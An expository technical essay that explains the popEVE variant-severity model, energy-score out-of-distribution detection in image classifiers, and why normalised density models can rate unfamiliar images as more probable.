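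The researchers fit the curve with a Gaussian process, so they don't have to choose its shape in advance. The curve gives the log-odds of finding a replacement in people, instead of in sequences from a family. Suppose participants carry 10% of the replacements in protein A that score about as badly as A's variant, but only 0.5% of the comparable replacements in protein B. The log-odds are then −2.2 for A and −5.3 for B. B's variant is now more worrying, although it disrupts its protein less, because people seem to tolerate little change in that protein.

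The population data give the model a basis for comparing inputs, as did the average ratings that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski added to their reward model's training. Orenbuch and colleagues report that the order of variants within each protein stays largely the same, so most of the new information concerns differences between proteins.

A variant might be missing from UK Biobank for reasons other than harm. Most of the 19 possible replacements at a position require two or three DNA changes at once, so they hardly ever arise. Some genes also mutate more often than others. The curve's only input is the evolutionary score, so it cannot separate these causes from harm. As a result, a protein whose gene rarely mutates may appear less tolerant than it is.

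Recessive diseases may cause the opposite error. A person with one harmful copy of a gene behind a recessive disease is usually healthy and can take part in the study, so the variant counts as "seen". popEVE does give worse scores to genes behind dominant diseases, where one harmful copy is enough to cause disease, than to genes behind recessive ones.

Orenbuch and colleagues deliberately ignore how common each variant is, so one carrier counts as much as 100,000. This discards information, but it limits the bias that arises when most participants have European ancestry. They found similar score distributions for rare variants across the ancestry groups in gnomAD. They also cite an independent analysis by Pathak and colleagues (2024), which found minimal bias in popEVE and significant bias in three widely used competing models.

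### Tests on patients and volunteers

The main test used 31,058 patients with severe developmental disorders. It focused on de novo variants, which appear in a child but in neither parent. The controls were unaffected siblings of people with autism.

popEVE separated diagnosed patients from these controls with an average precision of 0.97, compared with 0.94 for AlphaMissense, the next best model. On such a scale the improvement looks small. It is much larger when the models have to avoid false alarms among ordinary adults. At a threshold that finds half of the diagnosed patients, 11% of UK Biobank participants have a variant that popEVE scores as equally severe. For AlphaMissense the figure is 44%. Orenbuch and colleagues used the version of popEVE trained on gnomAD for this comparison, which avoids testing the model on the same participants it learned from.

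Ordinary benchmarks test models within one gene at a time, so they would not have shown this difference. Orenbuch and colleagues note that one such benchmark is too coarse to distinguish the best models, and that the order of these models changed considerably between the benchmark's 2019 and 2020 editions.

popEVE also gave worse scores to variants behind disorders that kill in childhood than to those behind disorders that kill adults, and it separated the two groups better than every competitor. This is direct evidence that its scale reflects severity, at least for diseases that doctors already recognise.

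Orenbuch and colleagues identified 123 genes as new candidate causes of developmental disorders. While the paper was under review, a database of confirmed developmental disorder genes added 25 of them. They also found that 91% of the most suspicious variants lie close to where the protein touches another molecule, although popEVE uses no information about protein structure. The variants' location suggests that they disrupt their proteins, but provides little support for the claim that the disruption causes disease.

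In another independent analysis that Orenbuch and colleagues cite, Finucane (2024) found popEVE to be the leading method for identifying likely causes of severe developmental disorders. The paper's title distinguishes a "variant-to-gene" from a "gene-to-disease" component of performance. The population data are meant to supply the gene-to-disease component. Both independent analyses appeared before the final version of popEVE.

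### What a score means for one patient

Orenbuch and colleagues call a variant severe if its popEVE score is below −5.056. They chose this threshold by fitting two bell curves to the scores of de novo variants from patients and controls. A variant at the threshold has a 99.99% probability of belonging to the more harmful group. This is not the probability that the variant caused the patient's disorder.

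The patient data give a lower figure. The patients had about 15 times as many severe de novo variants as normal mutation rates would produce, so about one in 15 of these variants, or 7%, would be expected by chance. That leaves an average chance of about 93% that such a variant contributes to the disorder. For variants with scores between −5.056 and −4.617, the patients had five times as many as expected, and the same calculation gives 80%.

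Even these figures apply only to de novo variants in children with severe developmental disorders. About 20,000 UK Biobank participants (4%) also carry at least one variant below the severe threshold, and most of them presumably have no such disorder. The same score can therefore be much stronger evidence for a diagnosis in one person than in another. *AI-Assisted WES Variant Interpretation in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* similarly warns that CADD, an older score that also draws on variants found in the population, estimates how damaging a variant is, not the probability that it causes disease. Estimating that probability would require calibrating the score on patients with known diagnoses.

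Diagnosis from the child's DNA alone is the most demanding use, because inherited variants are then candidates too. Of 9,859 patients, 513 had a severe de novo variant, and in 98% of these 513 it scored worst among all the patient's rare missense variants. This is strong evidence that scores from different proteins can be compared at the severe extreme. But Orenbuch and colleagues expected about 2,700 of the patients to have a disorder caused by a de novo missense variant. The threshold for "severe" identifies at most a fifth of them, so a variant that scores above it may still be the cause.

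The amount of data behind a score also varies. A score of −5.056 corresponds to a 0.6% chance that someone in the population carries such a variant. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, we would need nearly 500 comparable replacements, with none of them seen in the population. A protein of 100 amino acids has only 1,900 possible replacements, so its curve depends heavily on the assumption of smoothness. The Gaussian process estimates how uncertain the curve is, but the popEVE score includes only the average, so two variants can have the same score even if one has far more evidence behind it.

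popEVE also cannot rate variants that cut a protein short, so it cannot tell whether one of those is a likelier cause than the worst missense variant. Orenbuch and colleagues excluded patients with variants predicted to destroy a protein's function when they searched for new causes. They name interactions between proteins as the next thing to add.

According to the Broad Institute's *New AI model could speed rare disease diagnosis*, a clinician in Barcelona has made several diagnoses with popEVE's help, though Orenbuch describes the model only as "a step closer" to everyday use. Many of the new candidate genes can't be confirmed until more patients are found, because in 104 of them the suspicious variants occurred in only one or two people.

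## The energy score of an image classifier as a test for unfamiliar inputs

popEVE can compare variants from different proteins because its training includes data on which variants people carry. A popular method in image recognition also compares energy levels between inputs, but without any additional data. An image classifier picks from a fixed list of classes, so if it knows only ten kinds of object, it will call a photograph of a house number one of the ten. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed catching such images with an energy that any trained classifier already provides. If an image's energy is above a threshold, the system treats the image as out-of-distribution.

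Before then, the usual method was to reject images with low softmax confidence, the probability the classifier gives its top class. But classifiers often assign very high confidence to images unlike any in their training data.

### From logits to an energy

A classifier with K classes outputs K logits, f₁(x) to f_K(x), and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ exp(fᵢ(x))

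This is the Gibbs formula with β = 1 and E(x, y) = −f_y(x), so the denominator is the partition function Z(x). The energy score is minus its logarithm:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(fᵢ(x))

For logits of 5, 1 and 0, the exponentials of the logits sum to 152.1, nearly all of it from the largest logit, and the energy score is −5.02. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) splits minus the energy into the largest logit and a remainder that is never negative. The remainder is minus the log of the top class's probability, so it is only 0.01 when the classifier is 99% confident.

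Liu and colleagues justify the score in terms of probability density, which measures how common images of a given kind are. If p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where Z is the same for all images, a lower energy means a higher density. They add that ordinary training lowers the energy of the training images, and conclude that energies are "provably aligned with the density of inputs".

"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" illustrates the advantage of energy over softmax confidence with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The classifier is given one image from CIFAR-10 and one from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Its softmax confidence is 1.0 for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for the SVHN image, which hardly separates them. Their energies are −11.19 and −7.11, so a rule that accepts only energies below −9 would accept the first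 image and reject the second.

### An offset that the training loss ignores

As in the offset-and-scale test, adding an amount c(x) to all ten logits of an image changes neither the probabilities nor the cross-entropy loss. But it does change the energy score:

−log Σ exp(fᵢ(x) + c(x)) = E(x) − c(x)

Adding 5 to every logit of the house number lowers its energy from −7.11 to −12.11, which is below the photograph's energy, so the threshold of −9 would accept both images. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) also notes this sensitivity to shifts in the logits.

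The density formula does not remove this freedom. We can write p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z for any energy with a finite Z, but that doesn't make p(x) the density of the training images. Training never computes this Z, as with EORM's formula for the probability of a solution. Cross-entropy training also lacks the step in likelihood training that raises the energy of images to which the model assigns too high a density.

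Training with cross-entropy doesn't always lower the energy of a training image either. A small gradient descent step on the logits raises the correct class's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that class's probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own class's probability. If the classifier gives the correct class 1% and a wrong class 99%, the step raises the energy because the largest logit falls. If the classifier already favours the correct class, the step makes it more confident and lowers the energy.

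Even so, the density interpretation is still used. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) treats low energy as a sign that an image comes from a dense region of the data, and uses energy to measure how unfamiliar an input is.

### Why the score can still work

The offset usually causes less trouble than it could because the same gradient pushes the correct logit up by 1 − p and the others down by a total of 1 − p, so the pushes sum to zero. In most classifiers, each logit is the dot product of that class's weight vector and a feature vector that the rest of the network computes from the image, plus a constant called a bias. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the K weight vectors therefore sum to zero, as do the updates to the biases, so the average weight vector and the average bias keep their initial values.

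An image's average logit across classes is the dot product of the average weight vector and the image's features, plus the average bias. If both averages are zero, the average logit is zero for every image, including images unlike the training data. Adding the same constant to all of an image's logits would not change the loss, but training never introduces such a shift.

With the average logit at zero, the energy depends only on the class probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives log P(i | x) = fᵢ(x) + E(x). Averaging over the K classes removes the logits and leaves

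E(x) = (1/K) Σ log P(i | x)

The energy is then the average log-probability of the classes. We can also write this as

−E(x) = log K + D(u ‖ P)

Here u is the uniform distribution, which gives every class a probability of 1/K, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The divergence is zero when the classifier gives every class the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities of some classes approach zero. On this reading, the energy score measures how far the predicted probabilities are from uniform, not how common the image is.

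The table shows the energy for ten classes when the probability left over from the top class is spread evenly over the other nine.

| Confidence in the top class | Energy |
|---|---|
| 10% (undecided) | −2.30 |
| 90% | −4.06 |
| 99% | −6.12 |
| 99.9% | −8.19 |
| 99.99% | −10.27 |

The last two confidences both round to 1.00, but the corresponding energies differ by about 2. Liu and colleagues' two images are a similar case. If their logits are centred, the energy gap mostly reflects a difference in very small probabilities, which is lost when the confidence is rounded.

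The energy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Suppose that a classifier gives "cat" and "dog" 50% each and every other class one in a million. Its softmax confidence is only 50%, but with centred logits its energy is −11.19, the same as for Liu and colleagues' photograph. The confidence is low because two animals share the probability, even though every other class is almost ruled out. The energy therefore measures something different from confidence, and is sometimes better for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

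With only two classes, the energy and the softmax confidence rank all images in the same order, because the energy becomes ½ log(p(1 − p)), which falls steadily as the top probability p rises from 50% to 100%.

The derivation also weakens one of the arguments for using energies. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that common networks can have arbitrarily high softmax confidence on inputs far from the training data. With centred logits, as the top probability approaches 1, all the others approach zero and the energy falls without limit. An image far from the training data that produces extreme confidence will therefore also have very low energy.

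### When the logits are centred

The derivation requires a temperature of 1, a separate weight vector for each class in the last layer, and a loss whose gradient sums to zero over the classes, such as cross-entropy. It also requires the average weight vector and the average bias to be zero, or so small that the average logit hardly varies between images.

Random starting weights do not average exactly to zero. If their average stays at its starting value, the average logit can still change as the network learns new features. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, removes this remaining average. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives that the sum of these weights decays exponentially to zero, and tracks it in an image classifier, VGG-16, trained with gradient descent on random batches. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) connects this behaviour to a symmetry of the loss,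 which does not change when the parameters just before a softmax all shift by the same amount.

The optimiser Adam can break the balance because it divides each weight's update by a measure of that weight's recent gradients, so updates that would have cancelled may no longer cancel. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) shows that the updates to a language model's output vectors sum to zero under plain gradient descent but not necessarily under Adam. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) links the resulting drift to growth in the average logit, and suggests that higher learning rates and longer training make it worse. The same arithmetic applies to an image classifier trained with Adam.

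Users can fix the offset by definition, rather than rely on the training history, by subtracting each image's average logit before computing the energy. This also discards any useful information in the average logit, so experiments are needed to show whether it improves detection.

When Liu and colleagues divided the logits by a temperature T, detection got worse as T rose from 1 to 1,000. This fits the derivation because, at high temperatures, the energy score is approximately −T log K minus the average logit. The first term is the same for every image, and centring makes the second uninformative.

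### A large gain at one threshold

Liu and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 classifier on unfamiliar images from six other datasets. They set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of the familiar images, then counted the unfamiliar images it accepted. On average, the detector wrongly accepted 51.04% of the unfamiliar images when it used softmax confidence and 33.01% when it used the energy score. The energy score requires almost no extra computation, because the classifier has already computed the logits.

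A second measure shows a much smaller gain. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so 50% is chance. It doesn't depend on a threshold. The average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and on two of the six datasets it fell:

| Unfamiliar images | Wrongly accepted: softmax / energy | AUROC: softmax / energy |
|---|---|---|
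| Textures | 59.28% / 52.79% | 88.50% / 85.22% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 48.49% / 35.59% | 91.89% / 90.96% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 59.48% / 40.14% | 88.20% / 89.89% |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80% / 8.26% | 95.65% / 98.35% |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15% / 27.58% | 91.37% / 94.24% |
| iSUN | 56.03% / 33.68% | 89.83% / 92.62% |

The energy score helps most at the chosen threshold. Over all pairs of images, it orders them about as well as softmax confidence does. It did slightly worse than softmax confidence on two datasets, one of which includes the house number in the paper's illustration.

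With a CIFAR-100 classifier, AUROC rose from 75.53% to 79.56%, a clearer improvement in ordering. But the detector still wrongly accepted 73.60% of the unfamiliar images, down from 80.41%.

An energy above the threshold also does not give the probability that an image is unfamiliar, because that probability depends on what share of the incoming images are unfamiliar. If 100 of 1,000 images were unfamiliar, the CIFAR-10 detector would flag about 67 of them and 45 of the 900 familiar ones, so 60% of its warnings would be right. If only 10 of the 1,000 were unfamiliar, 12% of its warnings would be right, even with the same threshold and energies.

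The paper's comparisons also cast doubt on density as the explanation. A model trained jointly on images and labels, whose energy is meant to follow the density, had an AUROC of 0.67 on house numbers, against 0.91 for the ordinary classifier's energy. One reviewer, whose comments appear in NeurIPS's *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), asked why the results differed so much when the two scores have the same form apart from a constant. The two models were trained differently.

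### Fine-tuning with outliers

Liu and colleagues also offer a way to make energy levels part of the training. They continue to train the classifier for ten rounds on its usual images and on outliers, a large collection of unlabelled images from the web with the CIFAR images removed. To the cross-entropy they add a penalty:

max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

Here x_in is a familiar image and x_out an outlier. For CIFAR-10, m_in is −23 and m_out is −5, so a familiar image adds to the loss if its energy is above −23, and an outlier does if its energy is below −5. Like the square-square loss in LeCun and colleagues' tutorial, this penalty depends on the energy levels themselves, so adding 50 to an outlier's logits would now make the loss much larger.

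The logits also no longer stay centred under the penalty, because its gradient does not sum to zero over the classes and so can move the average logit. With centred logits, an energy of −23 would require the classifier to give each class it does not predict a probability of about one in 100 billion. Raising all ten logits by the same amount can produce the same energy without changing any probability. Fine-tuning can therefore separate familiar images from outliers by changing this shared offset, which does not affect cross-entropy.

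The detector then wrongly accepted 3.32% of the unfamiliar images. Outlier Exposure, an earlier method that trains the classifier to give outliers equal probabilities for all classes, wrongly accepted 8.53% when trained on the same outliers. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 47.55% for the energy detector and 58.10% for Outlier Exposure. Accuracy on familiar images hardly changed.

Liu and colleagues report in a footnote that they also tried a simpler penalty with a single margin, max(0, E(x_in) − E(x_out) + m). The difference between the two energies could be stable, but the energies themselves did not settle. This is expected from the offset-and-scale test, because a constant added to all energies cancels in the difference. Such a constant does not affect detection with one model if the threshold shifts by the same amount. Using two separate margins removes this freedom to shift the energies,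 and it also made training more stable.

Energies from before and after fine-tuning are not comparable, as another NeurIPS reviewer observed. The original classifier assigns an energy of −11.19 to a familiar photograph, but in the fine-tuned classifier that value falls between the two margins, where the loss penalises both familiar images and outliers.

After fine-tuning, a low energy is evidence that an image resembles the familiar training images more than it resembles the outliers. The fine-tuned score has a firmer basis than the original, but it depends on how well the outliers represent the unfamiliar inputs the system will receive. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that Outlier Exposure improved detection on most of their datasets but not on handwritten digits, which look little like the photographs they used as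 outliers. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced images of familiar objects. They did not test the energy penalty, which does not constrain the class probabilities of outliers and might reduce accuracy less.

### Results on later benchmarks

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 detection methods under the same conditions. It divided unfamiliar images into "near" ones, which are hard to tell from the training data, and "far" ones, which are easier. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, pictures of other everyday objects are near and handwritten digits are far. The table gives the AUROC of softmax confidence, then that of the energy score.

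| Training images | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% / 87.6% | 90.7% / 91.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% / 80.9% | 77.8% / 79.8% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.3% / 82.5% | 90.1% / 90.9% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.0% / 75.9% | 85.2% / 89.5% |

The energy score was better on far images in all four benchmarks and slightly worse on near ones in three. No method was best everywhere. On the 1,000-class benchmark, the largest logit alone reached 76.5% and 89.6%, so including the other logits did not help there.

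Zhang and colleagues trained the first three classifiers using gradient descent with momentum and weight decay. For the CIFAR classifiers, the training settings should shrink the average output weight vector to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting size, so the logits should be almost perfectly centred. The small differences in the table therefore fairly represent how the energy score performs without an offset problem.

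The benchmark leaves out the resized LSUN images that Liu and colleagues used, because visible artifacts make them too easy to detect. The earlier gain remains without them, as the share of wrongly accepted images still falls from 50.8% to 34.1% over the other five datasets.

Since then, the choice of network has turned out to matter a great deal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found that softmax confidence, the largest logit and the energy score change places from one network to another. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, report a clear split on ImageNet:

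| Network | Softmax confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 80.6% | 82.7% |
| RegNet (convolutional) | 87.1% | 92.1% |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 81.5% | 77.3% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 79.8% | 70.7% |

A drifting average logit is one possible reason for the poor results with transformers, which developers usually train with a version of Adam. The networks also differ in design and other parts of their training. Subtracting each image's average logit from its logits and repeating the test would show how much of the poor performance comes from the average logit.

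Gursoy and Mansard make a different correction, subtracting from each class's logit its average over up to 5,000 familiar images. This removes a constant bias toward some classes but not offsets that vary between images, because the subtracted values are the same for every image. In their comparison, the correction made little difference (AUROC was 81.27% with it and 81.82% without), so constant class biases are not what limits the score.

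On images with small changes designed to fool the classifier, the energy score's AUROC fell to between 54.6% and 70.3%, depending on the network. TriScore, which combines the corrected energy with two tests of how stable a prediction is, reached 62.1% to 72.0%, so the energy is more useful when combined with other signals.

*Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the offset, which it calls "logit shift", while training networks that classify the points of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Its method penalises differences between points in the sum of their logits, which pushes every point towards the same average logit. A second penalty evens out the overall size of the logits. When the unfamiliar points had altered links, the share of errors at the 95% threshold was on average 28.4 percentage points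 lower than with an earlier energy method, over three datasets. The gain comes from both penalties together. It is probably larger than it would be for images, because the new and earlier methods both average energies over linked points, so one extreme value can distort the scores of its neighbours.

### Uncertain about the label or unfamiliar with the image

Li and colleagues object to using a classifier's logits to detect unfamiliar images, because logits indicate which known class fits best and how clearly, not whether the image comes from a different source. They argue that no better formula for combining the logits can fix this, because training only on familiar classes does not require a classifier to learn what sets them apart from everything else. For example, a network that separates cars from trucks may rely on features that a dog happens to share with trucks.

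They tested this case with a small network trained on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10. It classified dogs as trucks, and its confidence for the dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence for real trucks. The energy score does no better here, because with two classes and centred logits it ranks images exactly as confidence does.

The opposite error occurs when a familiar image is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and the classifier divides its probability among them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the training list. Scores based on logits separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The cat and dog example suggests that an energy score could tolerate such ambiguity, but only if the classifier assigns very little probability to the remaining classes.

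On pictures of stripes, all the logit methods did about as well as chance, because the classifiers were as confident about stripes as about familiar objects. Stripes are one category in a texture dataset. Over the whole dataset, Gursoy and Mansard measured an AUROC of 88.7% for the energy score with ResNet-50, so a good average can hide a category that the score misses almost completely.

Li and colleagues also tested 14 ImageNet classifiers on three sets of unfamiliar images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, each of the four logit methods, including the energy score, wrongly accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average. The energy score of a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another also wrongly accepted 95% of the examples from one unfamiliar dataset and 88% from another.

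These experiments agree with the centred-logit derivation, in which the energy measures how strongly the classifier favours some classes over others. The score can still be useful because this preference is often weaker for unfamiliar images, which is why the score reaches an AUROC of about 90% on the far images in three of Zhang and colleagues' four benchmarks. Li and colleagues accept that such methods can do reasonably well on benchmarks and that training on larger and more varied data helps, but they argue that this success depends on a correlation that can fail without warning for a particular kind of image.

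They also call part of the error irreducible. For each network, they trained a new linear classifier on the network's features to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, using examples of both. Even with the largest network, the error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5%. This is strong evidence that the features lack some of the necessary information, though a more flexible classifier might recover part of it.

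Even a correct density would not guarantee that a model detects unfamiliar images, as normalised image models show, because detection also depends on what those images are like. Li and colleagues consider an extra class for "anything else" the most natural fix, similar to the empty answer in ZeroPoint. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

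## Normalised image models that rate unfamiliar pictures as more probable

Classifier training never computes the partition function over all images, so a classifier's energy score need not follow the density of the training images. Some image models are normalised by construction, and testing them can show whether knowing the partition function would have solved the problem.

A normalising flow is one such model. It turns random noise into an image through a series of reversible steps, each of which stretches or squeezes the space around the image by an amount that can be calculated. Since the density of the noise is known, these amounts give the exact density of any image. The negative log of that density is an energy with Z = 1, so there is no need to estimate Z, and the energies of two images can be compared directly.

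### House numbers under a model of CIFAR-10

Christopher Bishop proposed rejecting low-density inputs in 1994, and the idea seemed practical once flows could model photographs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested it in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then computed the densities it assigned to new CIFAR-10 photographs and to SVHN house numbers. They repeated the test by training on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and comparing new images from that set with MNIST (handwritten digits).

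The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. Lower numbers mean higher density.

| Trained on | Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, or a density ratio of roughly 10^994 in favour of the house numbers. A detector that rejected low densities would therefore discard the CIFAR-10 images first. Images of a single flat colour had an even higher density, at 0.589 bits per value.

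The same thing happened with two other kinds of model, with the average of five flows, and throughout Glow's training. But a flow trained on house numbers gave lower densities to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

The effect persists in newer models. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) reports it in a diffusion model. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reports it in a flow trained with flow matching. Density in that model separated house numbers from photographs with an AUROC of 0.105, which means a random house number had a lower density than a random photograph only about one time in ten.

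### Simple pictures score high

The house-number images in SVHN have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. Nalisnick and colleagues write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. When they moved the pixels of either set towards grey, the model densities of the images rose.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) offer a broader explanation in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, arguing that density mostly reflects how simple a picture is. They took images of random noise and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks, until each image was one flat colour. The density under a CIFAR-10 model rose at every stage, though the images never looked any more like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. Across a dozen datasets, the correlation between log-density and the size of the compressed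 image file was below −0.9. File size alone would have detected unfamiliar images about as well as the density did.

This makes sense for a model that predicts one pixel value at a time. It learns from CIFAR-10 that neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and that rule predicts the pixels of a plain house number even better than those of a frog photograph.

An identity that Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, take from earlier work shows when this can reverse the order. Let P be the familiar images, Q the unfamiliar ones and p the model. Then

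average of log p over P − average of log p over Q = D(Q ‖ p) − D(P ‖ p) + H(Q) − H(P)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. For a perfect model, p equals P and D(P ‖ p) is zero. Even then, the unfamiliar images get the higher average if their entropy is lower than that of the familiar images by more than D(Q ‖ P).

Researchers dispute whether this explains the house-number result. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute the result to errors in the models. If house numbers never occur among CIFAR-10 photographs, their true density is zero, D(Q ‖ P) is infinite and a perfect model would rate them as less probable than the photographs. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, answer that even the slightest random noise in the pixels makes every density positive.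 But a positive density can still be tiny, so this does not show that a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would rate house numbers as more probable. Model error probably accounts for part of the result.

However, fitting the training data better does not reliably solve the problem. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows detected unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones in most cases, and Li and colleagues reject generative models as a principled solution. The more flexible form of energy-based models does not help much either. Elflein (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, found that plain energy-based models did no better than other density models on most datasets.

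### Where the samples of a Gaussian lie

Even a perfectly known density can be highest where samples almost never fall. Suppose that each of 3,072 pixel values follows an independent bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that 0 stands for mid-grey. Apart from a constant, the energy of an image x is half its squared distance from the all-grey image:

E(x) = ½‖x‖²

The squared distance of a sample from the all-grey image averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78. Nearly all samples therefore lie between 53 and 58 units from that image, and the average energy of a sample is 1,536. The all-grey image has energy 0, so its density is e^1536, or about 10^667, times that of an ordinary sample. The chance of drawing a sample within 50 units of it is still less than one in a trillion, because there are vastly more possible images farther out, which outweighs the lower density there.

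Halving the contrast of an ordinary sample reduces its distance from about 55 to 28 and its energy from 1,536 to 384. The model hardly ever generates such washed-out images, but it gives them all a higher density than the images it does generate. SVHN seems to occupy the same position relative to CIFAR-10.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that flows behave like this Gaussian. It calls the region that contains almost all the samples the typical set. It notes in support that the CIFAR-10 flow never generated anything that looked like a house number, even though it gave images of house numbers high densities.

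### A change of coordinates can reverse the order

Le Lan and Dinh object that a density is probability per unit, and the unit depends on how we record the input. Their objection holds even in one dimension and for a perfect model.

Suppose the brightness x of a pixel lies between 0 and 1 and has the density p(x) = 0.5 + x. A second camera records the same light as z = x². This loses no information, since x is the square root of z. The density of z is the density of x divided by the slope dz/dx = 2x.

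| | Darker pixel | Brighter pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as x | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Density of x | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Recorded as z | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Density of z | 1.75 | 0.81 |

The brighter pixel has the higher density on the first camera and the lower density on the second, even though any given event has the same probability on both cameras. A pixel's value has a 1.4% chance of falling between 0.19 and 0.21 on the first camera, which is the same event as falling between 0.0361 and 0.0441 on the second. The first interval is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.008 wide, so the same 1.4% gives a density of 0.7 on the first camera and 1.75 on the second.

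The new camera adds log|dz/dx| to the energy of each input, and this offset differs between inputs. Normalisation rules out such offsets only within one choice of coordinates.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that for nearly any ranking of the inputs, some smooth, reversible relabelling produces densities in that order. Another relabelling makes the density the same everywhere, so that no input stands out. They argue that a sound detector, given unlimited data, should classify an input the same way under any encoding.

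Camera settings, film and image processing all change pixel values for reasons unrelated to familiarity, even though, as they concede, nobody stores photographs in a format designed to confuse a detector. Their argument means that the success of pixel densities depends on the choice of coordinates, which therefore needs its own justification. It does not prove that pixel densities will fail in a given application.

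Probabilities over a finite list of answers are not affected, because there is no interval to stretch. If a classifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.84, renaming the class "7" leaves the probability at 0.84. Redrawing the list, for example by splitting "truck" into "lorry" and "van", can change the probabilities, but the classifier is then answering a different question.

The coordinates cannot fully explain the result for the house numbers, though. Nalisnick and colleagues also tested a PixelCNN, which assigns an ordinary probability to each of the 256 possible values of every colour channel in a pixel. Although this model covers a finite set of images, it still gave higher probability to SVHN.

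Typicality also matters when the number of possible outcomes is finite. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with exactly ten tails. But there are 17 trillion sequences with ten tails, so one of them comes up 13% of the time, while 100 heads comes up about once in 38,000 attempts. Seeing 100 heads would rightly make us suspect a different coin, even though it is the most probable sequence for this one.

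### Dividing by a background model

One repair compares two densities for the same image. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a second model on copies of the training images in which they have replaced some pixel values at random. This background model should learn general features, such as large dark areas, but not the shapes of objects. The score is

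log p(x) − log p_background(x)

A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same slope, so the slope cancels from their ratio, much as Z(x) cancels from an energy gap. In the camera example, a background that is uniform in x, with density 1, has density 2.5 in z at the darker pixel and 0.625 at the brighter one. The ratio of the model's density to the background's is 0.7 at the darker pixel and 1.3 at the brighter one on both cameras.

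Ren and colleagues assume that an image has a background part and a meaningful part that are independent, that both models describe the background equally well, and that the main model is more sharply focused on the meaningful part. With this score, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.095 to 0.931. They used other unfamiliar images, grey versions of CIFAR-10, to choose the amount of random replacement, so the method relied on some examples of what it had to detect. On DNA from bacteria discovered after those in the training data, the AUROC rose less, from 0.626 to 0.755.

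Serrà and colleagues use an image compressor as the background model, which requires no second round of training. For Glow, the AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.083 to 0.950. For another model, PixelCNN++, the AUROC rose only slightly on CIFAR-100, which contains other everyday objects (from 0.526 to 0.535), and fell on TinyImageNet (from 0.642 to 0.589).

The background distribution is in effect a guess about what unfamiliar images look like. Le Lan and Dinh prefer ratios because they make this assumption explicit. Using a plain density threshold implicitly assumes a background that is uniform in whatever coordinates the data came in.

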